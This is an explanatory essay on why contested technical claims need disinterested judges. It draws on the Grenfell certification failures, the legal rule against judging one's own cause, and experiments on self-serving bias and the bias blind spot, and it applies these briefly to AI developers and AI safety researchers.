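# Why contested technical claims need disinterested judges

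## What a conflict of interest is, and what a disinterested judge is

A conflict of interest exists when someone who has to make a judgement has a stake that could sway it, whether or not it does. A disinterested judge is someone who has nothing to gain or lose from the answer, though they may still find the subject absorbing. Courts have refused for centuries to let people judge their own cases, and medicine, accounting and engineering have since adopted their own rules about conflicts of interest. The same issue now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers test their own systems and publish their own verdicts on how safe those systems are.

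Companies often hire a firm to say whether their product is safe, and the firm hopes they will come back. Makers of building products in Britain worked this way before the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in a London block of flats in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry described how commercial bodies issued certificates for such products and how manufacturers showed these to potential customers as a form of independent assurance. One of these bodies, the British Board of Agrément (BBA), certified an insulation product named K15 and a cladding panel named Reynobond 55. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* reproduces the Inquiry's finding that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between its need to attract and retain customers and its need to be rigorous and independent for the sake of anyone who might rely on its certificates.

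The Inquiry's findings distinguish four things that people often confuse: having a stake, being biased by it, being wrong and being dishonest. The BBA had a stake because it wanted the manufacturers' custom, and it would have had that stake even if every certificate had been faultless. By the Inquiry's account it was also biased, with "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". Its certificates were misleading about fire, but the stake was only part of the cause, since the Inquiry also blamed a lack of competence and technical expertise among the BBA's staff. It was manufacturers who were deliberately dishonest. Arconic, which made the cladding panel, concealed the panel's true danger from 2007 to 2017. It also caused the BBA to make statements on the certificate that Arconic knew were false, according to CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen*. Inside Housing's *Failed by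 incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* quotes the Inquiry's description of the BBA as "the victim of dishonest behaviour on the part of unscrupulous manufacturers".

The four can occur in other combinations. A certifier with the same stake as the BBA might judge without bias. A certifier biased toward approval might still be right, because the product happened to be safe. A certifier with no stake might be wrong through incompetence.

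An honest person may also be biased without noticing it, and psychologists have studied this in experiments. The Independent's *Subtle hand of interest* describes the case of Sydney Brandon, an emeritus professor of psychiatry. He wrote an angry letter to the *BMJ*, a medical journal, about a report on people who committed crimes under the influence of the sleeping pill Halcion. He thought the whole thing was exaggerated. He didn't realise that his extensive contacts with Upjohn, the drug's manufacturer, might have influenced his view until the journal sent him a conflict-of-interest form. He told the journal's readers that he had written "with no consciousness of the fact". This doesn't show that he was wrong about Halcion.

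### The standard definition

Most later writers start from the definition in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), which the political theorist Dennis Thompson published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as the welfare of patients or the validity of research. The secondary interest is typically money. The word "undue" matters because the secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself. A certifier needs income, for example, and its wish for customers becomes objectionable only when it takes priority over the accuracy of the certificate.

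Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, restated the definition in terms of risk. A conflict of interest requires circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk of undue influence. That belief rests on experience with similar cases, so it is not evidence about the person now in the situation. A surgeon with shares in a device maker can therefore have a conflict of interest even if the shares have never influenced the surgeon's decisions.

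Saying that someone has a conflict of interest under this definition is therefore not an accusation. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted nearly the same wording in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, and stressed that finding a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not about the professional in it. The committee knew that doctors and researchers still take offence. It noted that some institutions try to avoid this by using phrases such as "relationships with industry", but thought this softer language hides a serious risk.

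A person can have a conflict of interest even if money never influences their decisions. People with a conflict often reply that they would never let it, and they may well be telling the truth, but this doesn't show that they have no conflict. Thompson gives two reasons why rules on conflicts of interest do not look into individual motives. Weighing every motive behind a decision would be intrusive and would take many people away from more important work. It would also usually fail, because professional decisions involve many considerations and even the decision maker is not always fully aware of which ones counted.

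Thompson objects to policies that tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, as if an apparent conflict were a milder version of a real one. The concept exists for outsiders who cannot see motives, so every conflict of interest is in that sense an appearance. Once a secondary interest has distorted someone's judgement, the matter has gone beyond a conflict of interest and become another offence, perhaps negligence or scientific misconduct.

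Conflicts of interest vary in severity, which Thompson measures by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to the person's normal income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has more discretion. A firm that depends on repeat orders from a few manufacturers therefore has a worse conflict than one that takes a single fee. The concept can become silly when it is applied to trivial interests. The Ash Center at Harvard reports a case that Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung use as a warning, in which officials barred an education economist from work on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, had a student loan.

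### No one may judge their own cause

The law had a rule about such situations long before medicine defined them. Lawyers and philosophers gave different reasons for the rule, and those differences affect what one should expect it to achieve.

In early seventeenth-century London, the College of Physicians held the sole right to license medical practice. Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, began to practise in the city in 1606. The College's censors, who policed the profession, examined him, found his answers inept, fined him £5 and ordered him to stop. He carried on, the College imprisoned him for seven days, and he sued for false imprisonment. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Sir Edward Coke, Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, ruled for Bonham. Lawyers mostly remember the case for Coke's remark that the common law could hold an act of Parliament void, but one of his reasons for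 the ruling was that the censors could not be judges, ministers and parties all at once. They gave the sentence, issued the summons and stood to receive half of the forfeiture.

Coke objected to the combination of roles. He made no claim about what the censors were thinking, and none of the five reasons in that part of the judgment depends on whether they were right about Bonham's ability as a physician.

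*Iudex in propria causa*, a historical study of the rule, quotes a different argument for it from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes reasoned that everyone is presumed to act for their own benefit, so no one is fit to arbitrate their own case. Even if one party were perfectly fit, fairness would require letting the other party judge too, and with a judge on each side the dispute would remain unresolved. The second part of this argument does not depend on bias, so it applies even to a party who claims to be impartial.

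In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke considered an objection to his own theory, in which people who live without a government enforce the law of nature themselves. The objection was that self-love would make them partial to themselves and their friends, while ill nature and revenge would lead them to punish others too harshly. Locke agreed and proposed civil government as the remedy. His concern applies more widely than Coke's, because a judge who would not receive a fine may still favor his friends.

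James Madison gave the reason concisely in *Federalist 10* (1787) when he wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He treated bias as certain and corruption as only fairly likely, so on his account even a judge with an interest who keeps their integrity has a biased judgement. He then said that the rule applies with even greater reason to bodies of men. He had legislatures in mind, where landowners, manufacturers, merchants and lenders all vote on laws that settle their own disputes. His point about groups also bears on companies and professional bodies, although his claim that bias is certain was an assertion about human nature, which he did not support with measurements.

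### Disinterestedness as a property of institutions

Science appears to break the rule all the time. Researchers badly want their own theories to be true and judge their own results, yet science works tolerably well. The sociologist Robert Merton offered an explanation in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He named disinterestedness as one of four norms of science, but cautioned that it does not describe scientists' characters. Scientists have all sorts of motives, from curiosity to rivalry, and he argued that what distinguishes science is "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives".

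The control works because other experts can test a published result, and competition for priority gives them a reason to do so. Since a false claim could damage a scientist's reputation, honesty is in the scientist's own interest as well as right. Merton found no satisfactory evidence that science recruits people of unusual integrity. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, also reads Merton as treating disinterestedness as a feature of the institution rather than a trait of the individual.

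Merton wrote of a "virtual absence of fraud" in the annals of science, a premise that is hard to maintain now that the US government has an Office of Research Integrity to deal with research misconduct. His explanation, that scientists check one another's work, still stands because it predicts trouble wherever checking is weak. It also shows that an institution can sometimes reach a disinterested verdict even though its members are interested, provided that someone else has the skill, opportunity and motive to check them.

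### Kinds of stake

Money is the obvious stake, but there are others, and a single judge may have several of them.

- Money, in the form of fees, shares, patents or grants.
- Future work. The BBA's difficulty was less the fee for any one certificate than the customer it might lose.
- Career. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* counts promotion and recognition as interests, along with the wish to complete a research project.
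- Allegiance to friends, family, students, colleagues, an employer or a cause. The same office gives protecting the environment as an example of an interest, so a stake can be entirely public-spirited.
- Reputation, where one of the possible answers would make the judge look foolish.
- Past commitment. A philosopher who has defended a thesis in print, or an engineer who has already approved a design, would have to admit an error in order to change the verdict.

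Most formal rules deal only with financial interests. Thompson's explanation is that money is no more corrupting than other interests, but is easier to count and compare, so an institution can regulate it more fairly. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, go further and argue that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts, and that both need careful attention. The opposing worry is that if all these interests count, everyone has a conflict, and a company's payments then go unnoticed among ordinary personal attachments.

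Daily Nous' *Philosophical Conflicts of Interest* removes some of that worry by proposing that, for philosophers, the interest in coming to hold true beliefs does not count. Everyone who investigates a question has that interest, and it favours whichever answer is right, whereas a stake in one particular answer favours that answer even if it is wrong. Some of the problem remains, because specialists usually have friends, a reputation or earlier opinions in their field. Complete disinterest is probably rare among experts, so in practice people compare judges by how much they stand to gain or lose.

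### Why technical questions need the rule most

Someone accused of a conflict of interest might reply, "Judge my decision, not my finances." This is a better reply than "I would never let it influence me", and it would be a good one if anyone could check the decision. A shopper who can weigh flour at home, for example, doesn't need to ask who owns the scales in the shop.

Most people affected by a technical question cannot check the answer. Residents of a tower block cannot test how a cladding panel burns, which is why certificates exist. Thompson's response to the reply depends on this point, and he adds that people competent to judge a decision may be unable to do so until the damage is done. The National Academies committee observed that many decisions in research and clinical care involve several choices, each with plausible reasons behind it. In such cases even a competent reader cannot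 detect bias from the verdict alone, because an unbiased judge might have given the same one. The problem is probably worse for new technologies, because young fields have few settled methods. Thompson notes that settled methods leave a researcher less room for judgement, and so less room for improper influence.

Merton described the same weakness in science, where the controls he identified depend on qualified peers. When experts deal mainly with laypeople, he wrote, they acquire incentives to evade the norms of science, because the public often cannot tell a spurious claim to scientific authority from a genuine one. A company's safety claims to customers, investors or ministers carry the same risk unless a competent outsider can also examine the evidence.

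Competent outsiders are hard to find, because the people who can check a technical claim usually work in the field. The College of Physicians had a stake in Bonham's case, but it is not obvious who else in London could have examined him in medicine. *Conflicts of interest in healthcare* (McCartney, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) calls conflicts of interest a "wicked problem" because the knowledge and skills of people with conflicts are often valuable as well as potentially problematic. Thompson describes a scientist who discovered a promising treatment and holds the patent on it. Letting that scientist help design the clinical trial may be the only way to get a scientifically valid result.

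He suggests splitting the job in such cases. A researcher with a patent on the drug might advise on dosage and administration while someone without a stake serves as principal investigator. Proposals for expert tribunals divide the work in a similar way, with interested experts supplying the knowledge and others giving the verdict. Whoever gives the verdict must understand the advice well enough to notice when it is slanted, and in a small field such a person may be hard to recruit.

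## How a stake in the answer changes what people believe

Psychologists and economists have since tested Madison's claim about interest and judgement by studying self-serving bias, the tendency to reach the conclusion that benefits oneself or one's side. People with this bias believe what they say, so they are not lying.

The bias matters most on questions where nobody knows the right answer. Experimenters can measure it without knowing the answer by giving everyone the same information and assigning people to sides at random. If the two sides then give systematically different answers, at least one side is wrong, and only the assignment can explain the difference. The comparison can't show which side is wrong, or whether both are.

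Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used this method on 391 students at two leading American law schools. The students argued a mock Supreme Court appeal about insider trading in groups of three, with one representing the government, one representing the defendant and one playing the judge. They then predicted in an anonymous survey who would win at the Supreme Court. More than half of the government's advocates predicted a government victory, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's advocates, and the student judges fell in between. The gap appeared even though most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less, none had a client to please, and American law schools spend years teaching students that most legal questions can be argued either way.

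### How a stake becomes a belief

When an engineer has to say whether a design she approved last year is safe, her stake can affect her answer at four points, even if she means to be honest.

A stake in the answer can affect which evidence a person looks for. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, for example, negotiate pay by comparing their district with similar ones, and someone has to decide which districts are similar. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein surveyed negotiators from both sides and found a self-serving bias in the districts they chose for comparison. In his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the economist David Autor cautions that the survey was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have been answering strategically. An engineer makes a similar choice when she decides which earlier designs to compare hers with.

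A stake in the answer also affects how hard a person questions the evidence. A reader who likes a result tends to accept it quickly, while a reader who dislikes it checks the sample, the method and the author. Each of those checks may be reasonable, but applying them only to unwelcome results creates a bias, which psychologists call biased assimilation. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that one group of psychologists eliminated it by telling people to "consider the opposite".

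A stake in the answer affects how people interpret ambiguous evidence. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment about fair pay in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. When participants imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves, they thought fair pay for that work was $35.24 on average. When they imagined that the other person had, the average was $30.29. Both amounts are defensible, since fairness might mean the same hourly rate or something closer to equal pay.

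Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that background information about a dispute made the two sides' judgements of fairness more biased in simulated wage negotiations. This is probably because more information gives each side more facts to choose from. The finding matters for technical questions, which often involve a great deal of information.

A stake in the answer affects what comes to mind when a judge writes her verdict. Someone who has argued for a position remembers the arguments for it more easily than the arguments against it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, give the example of an auditor who has told a client how much her firm can help it succeed. When she must later judge whether the client is likely to survive, the reasons she gave earlier are still in her mind. Other experimenters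 have found that people conveniently forget unpleasant news.

The engineer would notice very little of this. People can observe little of how their own attention and memory work, so she is unaware of the evidence she passed over. She also never learns what she would have concluded if someone else had approved the design, and experimenters rely on that comparison to detect the bias.

Experience also does little to correct the bias. Babcock and colleagues point out that a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly, and do worse than expected each time, before suspecting their own judgement. Even then, the litigant might blame unfair judges. When the same researchers told people about the bias before a negotiation, this did not change how biased they were. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

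### A lawsuit with one file and two readings

If a stake changes what people believe by changing how they take in evidence, then people who read the evidence before learning which answer would benefit them should be less biased than people who knew from the start.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They paired participants, with one playing a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident and the other playing the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew that the other had the same pages. Each guessed how much a Texas judge who had read the file awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement.

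Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle out of court. Every five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees, with each $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file. The others read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before the negotiation.

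Twenty-eight percent of the pairs who knew their roles while reading failed to settle, compared with six percent of the pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake when they bargained, so tough bargaining alone can't explain the difference. The groups differed in whether participants had a side while they were reading.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model in which timing makes no difference. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication a success, partly because they found that participants who knew their roles gave more weight to the legal arguments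 that helped them, which fully accounted for the lower rate of settlement. That is generous, given that the result leans towards no effect. The original figures are probably too large, although Spamann's students show that being randomly assigned a side can shift people's opinions a good deal.

Babcock and colleagues found further evidence about the mechanism in 1997, when they ran a later version of the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students. All the students knew their roles before they read the file. Half of the pairs also had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. The table compares those pairs with the rest.

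| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The exercise made people pay attention to pages they had already read and gave them no new facts, which suggests they had been neglecting those pages. The study had only 49 pairs, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

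### What people say in public and estimate in private

The litigants might have been posturing, and the bonus for an accurate guess might have been too small to stop them. Moore and colleagues designed an experiment that separates what people say on behalf of a client from what they believe.

In one study, 112 people recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents commented on their clients' valuations and stated the most the buyer should consider paying and the least the seller should consider accepting. Both clients saw these recommendations.

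Each agent then wrote a private report for the experimenter alone, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors had valued the company at $14 million. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated for a client would have done best to drop the exaggeration in this report.

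| | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public: most the buyer should consider paying | $12.6 million | $20.0 million |
| Public: least the seller should consider accepting | $9.4 million | $16.2 million |
| Private estimate, with pay for accuracy | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |

The private estimates were nearly $8 million apart, slightly more than the gap between the two sides in either public recommendation, so the agents seem to have believed what they told their clients.

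The agents suspected that their role had biased them, and rated the bias in their private estimates at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But they badly underestimated its size. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimate by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts account for only about $1 million of the gap between the two sides' estimates. Even people who know they are biased, and try to correct for it, may therefore correct far too little.

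Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped for a bonus that the client could award at the end. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a flat fee still favoured their client, though they gained nothing by it. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. But it does show that removing a financial incentive needn't remove the bias if the person still works for one side.

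In a further experiment, all the agents received the flat fee, and the experimenters varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, while others spent a few minutes chatting about home towns and hobbies. The agents' private estimates again split by side, at $11.3 million and $16.5 million. Agents who had never met their client were somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. When the experimenters offered the agents a bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57% accepted, although only 25% of the estimates were that close.

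Spamann uses such results to argue for replacing the term "self-serving bias" with "role-induced bias". He argues that the bias persists after people leave the role, when they no longer have a motive to distort anything. On this view, people build a coherent story around the side they were given and keep believing it. The disagreement matters for remedies. If motives cause the bias, changing the rewards should reduce it, but if taking a side is enough to cause it, the judge must never have been on a side. Spamann thinks the mechanism matters little for a lawyer in the middle of a case, whose predictions will be wrong either way.

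### Learning about a commission too late

Experiments on advisers who earn a commission can help distinguish self-deception from lying. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they examined the investments, and others only after they had privately decided which investment was better. Those who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that earned them the commission.

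Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, took the idea further in experiments with 9,323 advisers. The set-up is simple enough that the right advice can be calculated exactly. Product A is an urn with three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, so a client who draws one ball gets $1.20 on average. Product B is equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls out of five, or bad, with two out of five. The adviser sees one ball drawn from B.

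If that ball is worth $2, the chance that B is good rises from one half to two thirds, and its expected value becomes $1.33, so the adviser should recommend B. If the ball is worth nothing, the chance falls to one quarter and the expected value to $1.00, so the adviser should recommend A. The adviser earns a 15-cent commission for recommending one of the products, which creates a conflict when that product has the lower expected value.

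Every adviser saw both the ball and the commission before making a recommendation, and only the order varied. The order mattered only when the ball and the commission pointed to different products. In those cases, advisers who saw the ball first were more likely to recommend the product that was best for the client.

This is hard to explain if biased advisers are only lying. A liar weighs the commission against the discomfort of cheating a client, and neither depends on whether the adviser learned of the commission before or after seeing the ball. The order should matter only if knowing about the commission changes how the adviser interprets the ball. The advisers' stated beliefs support this. When advisers saw a ball that went against their commission, their beliefs stayed closer to what they had been before.

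Part of the effect may not involve motive, because people tend to pay more attention to what they see first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia include this tendency in their model, and they describe their evidence that advisers exploit it as directional but weak. The timing result also does not rule out lying, since an adviser who understands what the ball indicates can still lie to earn the 15 cents.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose the order. When one of the orders cost money, 30% of advisers paid to see the ball first and 41% paid to see the commission first. The experimenters gave advisers their chosen order only three times in four, so that they could compare advisers who had the same preference but saw different orders. Among those who wanted to see the commission first, the ones who did were significantly more likely to recommend the product that paid them than the ones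 who saw the ball first. Some people apparently look for conditions in which they can deceive themselves, and the self-deception still works, so they are not entirely innocent even though they are not quite lying.

### What students in a laboratory cannot show

Most of these experiments paid small sums to students or people recruited online for about an hour of their time. A certifier who has worked with one manufacturer for ten years has much more to gain from a favourable verdict, but also has training, colleagues, professional rules and a reputation to lose. The experiments reproduce none of these conditions, so they can't measure the size of the bias in a real profession. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

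Professionals, like students, can be swayed by a stake in the answer. Moore and colleagues tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference.

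That gap is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is not overwhelming. But the stake was also very weak, because the auditors were only told to imagine an employer, and nobody met a client or stood to lose one. They also had good reason to be strict, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

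Experience may even strengthen this bias. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only participants who were too optimistic about a legal outcome were those assigned to roles in which they had extensive experience. This may be because experienced advocates can think of more arguments for their usual side, though a single result like this could have other explanations.

Evidence from real disputes points the same way but is harder to interpret. Spamann cites research that found practising lawyers' predictions lean towards their own clients. However, lawyers partly choose whom to represent, so some of them may have taken a case because they already thought it was strong. Random assignment solves this problem, but hardly any real profession permits it. Laboratory experiments are therefore good evidence that a stake can bias an honest person, but field studies are needed to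 show how often this happens and how large the bias is.

### Professions judging their own work

Breast cancer screening for women in their forties is a good example, because expert panels have read much the same trials and disagreed. Radiologists read the scans, which find some cancers early. But screening also produces false alarms and leads to treatment of some cancers that would never have caused harm, so a panel has to weigh the benefits against the harms.

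In a study published in 2012, Susan Norris and colleagues examined 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, written by 178 authors. Eight recommended routine screening for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk, and five of those eight had a radiologist among their authors. The other four had no radiologists, and primary care doctors made up a much larger share of their panels. A guideline was also more likely to favour routine screening if its lead author had recently published more on the diagnosis and treatment of breast disease.

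Twelve guidelines is a small sample, and nobody assigned radiologists to the panels at random. An organisation that already favours screening may invite radiologists to join its panel, and radiologists may know things about mammograms that family doctors don't. Family doctors also have a stake, since they deal with the worried patients and the follow-up appointments. The study therefore shows that a panel's composition correlates with its verdict, but it can't show which panels were right. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which had earlier declined to recommend routine screening for women in their forties, began recommending a mammogram every two years from the age of 40.

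Many professions now face the question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) can do their work. A translator or programmer who says it can't may be reporting expert knowledge, defending an income, or both. A simple theory of self-interest predicts that professionals will underrate AI.

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, carried out one of the few careful measurements of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Its trial involved 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly determined whether they could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers predicted that the tools would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools of early 2025 are now out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems.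 But these skilled programmers still misjudged their own work by a wide margin, in the direction that made AI look good.

Perhaps the programmers enjoyed the tools, or wanted to be the kind of programmer who gets the most out of them. METR did not set out to measure the effect of a stake, but its result is a reason not to infer the direction of someone's bias from their job title. People usually have several stakes, and an outsider may misjudge which one is influencing them.

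Hiding which work came from a machine can keep the judges' stake out of the comparison. In GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI test, experienced professionals compared work by AI models with work by people in their own occupation without knowing which was which. This is like showing an adviser the ball before telling them about the commission. It works only partly, because a professional may recognise a machine's style, and OpenAI had its own interest in the outcome when it chose the tasks.

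### A stake in alarm

Discussions of conflicts of interest usually concern people who benefit from saying that something is safe, but the same bias can make bad news convincing to people whose side benefits from it, and probably will. In the E-Settle experiment, the buyers' agents had clients who wanted a low valuation, and the agents' valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors'.

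Police interrogation is a related case because the interrogator's task is to find guilt. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which students played detectives investigating a mock theft. The experimenters told some of them that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. These expectations substantially affected whom the detectives believed guilty after the interview. The detectives also reported pressing hardest on the suspects who were innocent, presumably because an innocent person's denials looked like stubbornness. The experiment shows how a search for wrongdoing can produce apparent confirmation of it, but it is indirect evidence about stakes because it varied expectations and not rewards.

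Researchers who study the dangers of AI have a stake of this kind. Their salaries, grants and standing depend on the dangers being serious enough to deserve study. If someone proved that advanced AI posed no great risk, many of them would have to find other work, and some would have to retract the predictions that made them known. The same is true of campaigners against the technology. Critics known for claiming that AI is overrated have a different stake, because their reputations would suffer if the systems turned out to be very capable.

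Safety researchers have a professional interest in AI being dangerous, but they also have a personal interest in it being safe, since they and their families would be in danger too. When they say they would love to be wrong, they are often sincere. That doesn't cancel the professional interest, just as an oncologist who hopes that no patient has cancer may still be too quick to see a tumour. No experiment measures how these two interests balance out in AI safety researchers, and many of them also work for AI companies, which gives them a stake in reassuring people.

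The stakes may differ in size. Thompson's test of severity compares an interest with normal income. By that test, an employee with valuable shares in an AI company will often have a worse conflict than a researcher on an ordinary salary who could find another job. Someone who discounts the company's reassurance because of its interests should still discount the alarm somewhat, though not necessarily by the same amount.

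### Whether convictions count as conflicts of interest

Scholars of medical ethics disagree about whether nonfinancial interests, such as a safety researcher's reputation or a radiologist's faith in mammography, are conflicts of interest. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued that they are not in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). They pointed out that all researchers have beliefs, training and personal experience, which they can't give up the way they can sell shares or refuse a fee. They argued that calling these conflicts of interest makes the concept less clear and draws attention away from financial interests, where the evidence of systematic bias is strong. It could also give institutions a pretext for excluding people because of who they are or what they believe. Bero and Grundy would handle nonfinancial interests by being open about them and including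 people with different perspectives.

Wiersma and colleagues reject the distinction between financial and non-financial interests and argue that the two are hard to separate. A scientist with a famous theory gets grants and invitations because of it, so a threat to the theory also threatens their income. Wiersma and colleagues accept that non-financial interests have less evidence behind them. That may be because few people have collected it, since journals and universities have asked about payments for decades but rarely about friendships or past opinions.

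The experiments support Bero and Grundy's critics on the psychology. Agents paid a flat fee were biased towards their clients, and Spamann's students were biased towards a side they had held for less than an hour, with no money involved. A theory that someone has defended in print for twenty years probably has at least as much influence. Norris's finding about lead authors' publications fits this, although those authors may also have had financial interests.

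Bero and Grundy have the stronger argument about rules. A panel that excluded everyone with a prior opinion on mammography would have no one left who understood it. Some interests that people list as conflicts also don't favour a particular answer. A patient on a panel about their own disease cares intensely about the outcome but gains nothing if the panel approves a drug that doesn't work. The scientist who invented the drug would gain from that mistake, in reputation if not in money, and so has a conflict of interest even without a patent.

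## Whether integrity can offset the bias

Anyone who lets a drug's inventor help design its trial has to rely partly on the inventor's integrity, meaning a settled intention to judge honestly even against one's own interests. Most professions rely on integrity much more widely. Their members regularly judge things in which they have a stake, and they answer outsiders' objections by pointing to their own training and character.

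### The case for trusting professionals

Unlike the students in most of the experiments, a doctor or an auditor has spent years in training, often under seniors who would have noticed carelessness about the truth. She has accepted a code of conduct, and a professional body can take away her licence if she breaks it. She probably also thinks of honesty as part of being good at her job. Manship (2003), in *Undergraduate and Graduate Medical Education and the Pharmaceutical Industry*, quotes an appeal to this feeling in doctors as "professional patriotism", a regard for the honour of the profession that lets its members rise above personal gain.

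American law expects something similar of auditors, who check companies' accounts on behalf of the public even though the companies pay them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) quotes Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in 1984 that an auditor owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors, its shareholders and the investing public.

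Self-interest supports honesty too. A career lasts for decades and a single exposed falsehood can end it, as the partners of Arthur Andersen discovered.

Many professionals resent the suspicion that their financial interests influence their judgment. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, held hearings on whether accounting firms should sell consulting to the companies they audit. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the accountants' professional institute, testified, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He was probably sincere, and most of his colleagues probably followed the rules.

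All this is a good reason to expect that professionals will seldom lie, but a weaker reason to expect their judgement to be unbiased. For integrity to offset a sincere bias, honest people would have to notice that a stake is affecting their judgement and then correct for it by roughly the right amount.

### Whether honest people notice

People see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, using neutral words such as "tendency". One was letting self-interest influence one's view of the greater good. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75.

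Stanford students might justifiably think they reason better than the average American, so the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, to 5.05 against 5.85, but didn't disappear. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave a similar result.

Vanity alone does not explain the students' answers. They did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take, and if anything they rated themselves slightly worse. People admit to failings they can observe in themselves, at the time or soon afterwards, but deny those that leave no trace in memory.

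*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) explains that this happens because people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward. Suppose someone asks an auditor whether her fee affected her opinion. She goes back over her reasoning, remembers thinking about leases and revenue but not about the fee, and honestly answers no. An outsider can't see that reasoning and notices only that she approved the accounts of a client who pays her. She would give the same answer whether or not the fee had affected her, so her answer is almost worthless as evidence.

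Intelligence doesn't seem to help. Scopelliti and colleagues measured people's blind spots by how much less biased they thought they were than the average American, and found that the size of the blind spot was distinct from both intelligence and decision-making skill. People with a large blind spot gave less weight to other people's advice, and training against a different bias helped them less. The participants were recruited online, but a professional qualification seems unlikely to reverse the pattern.

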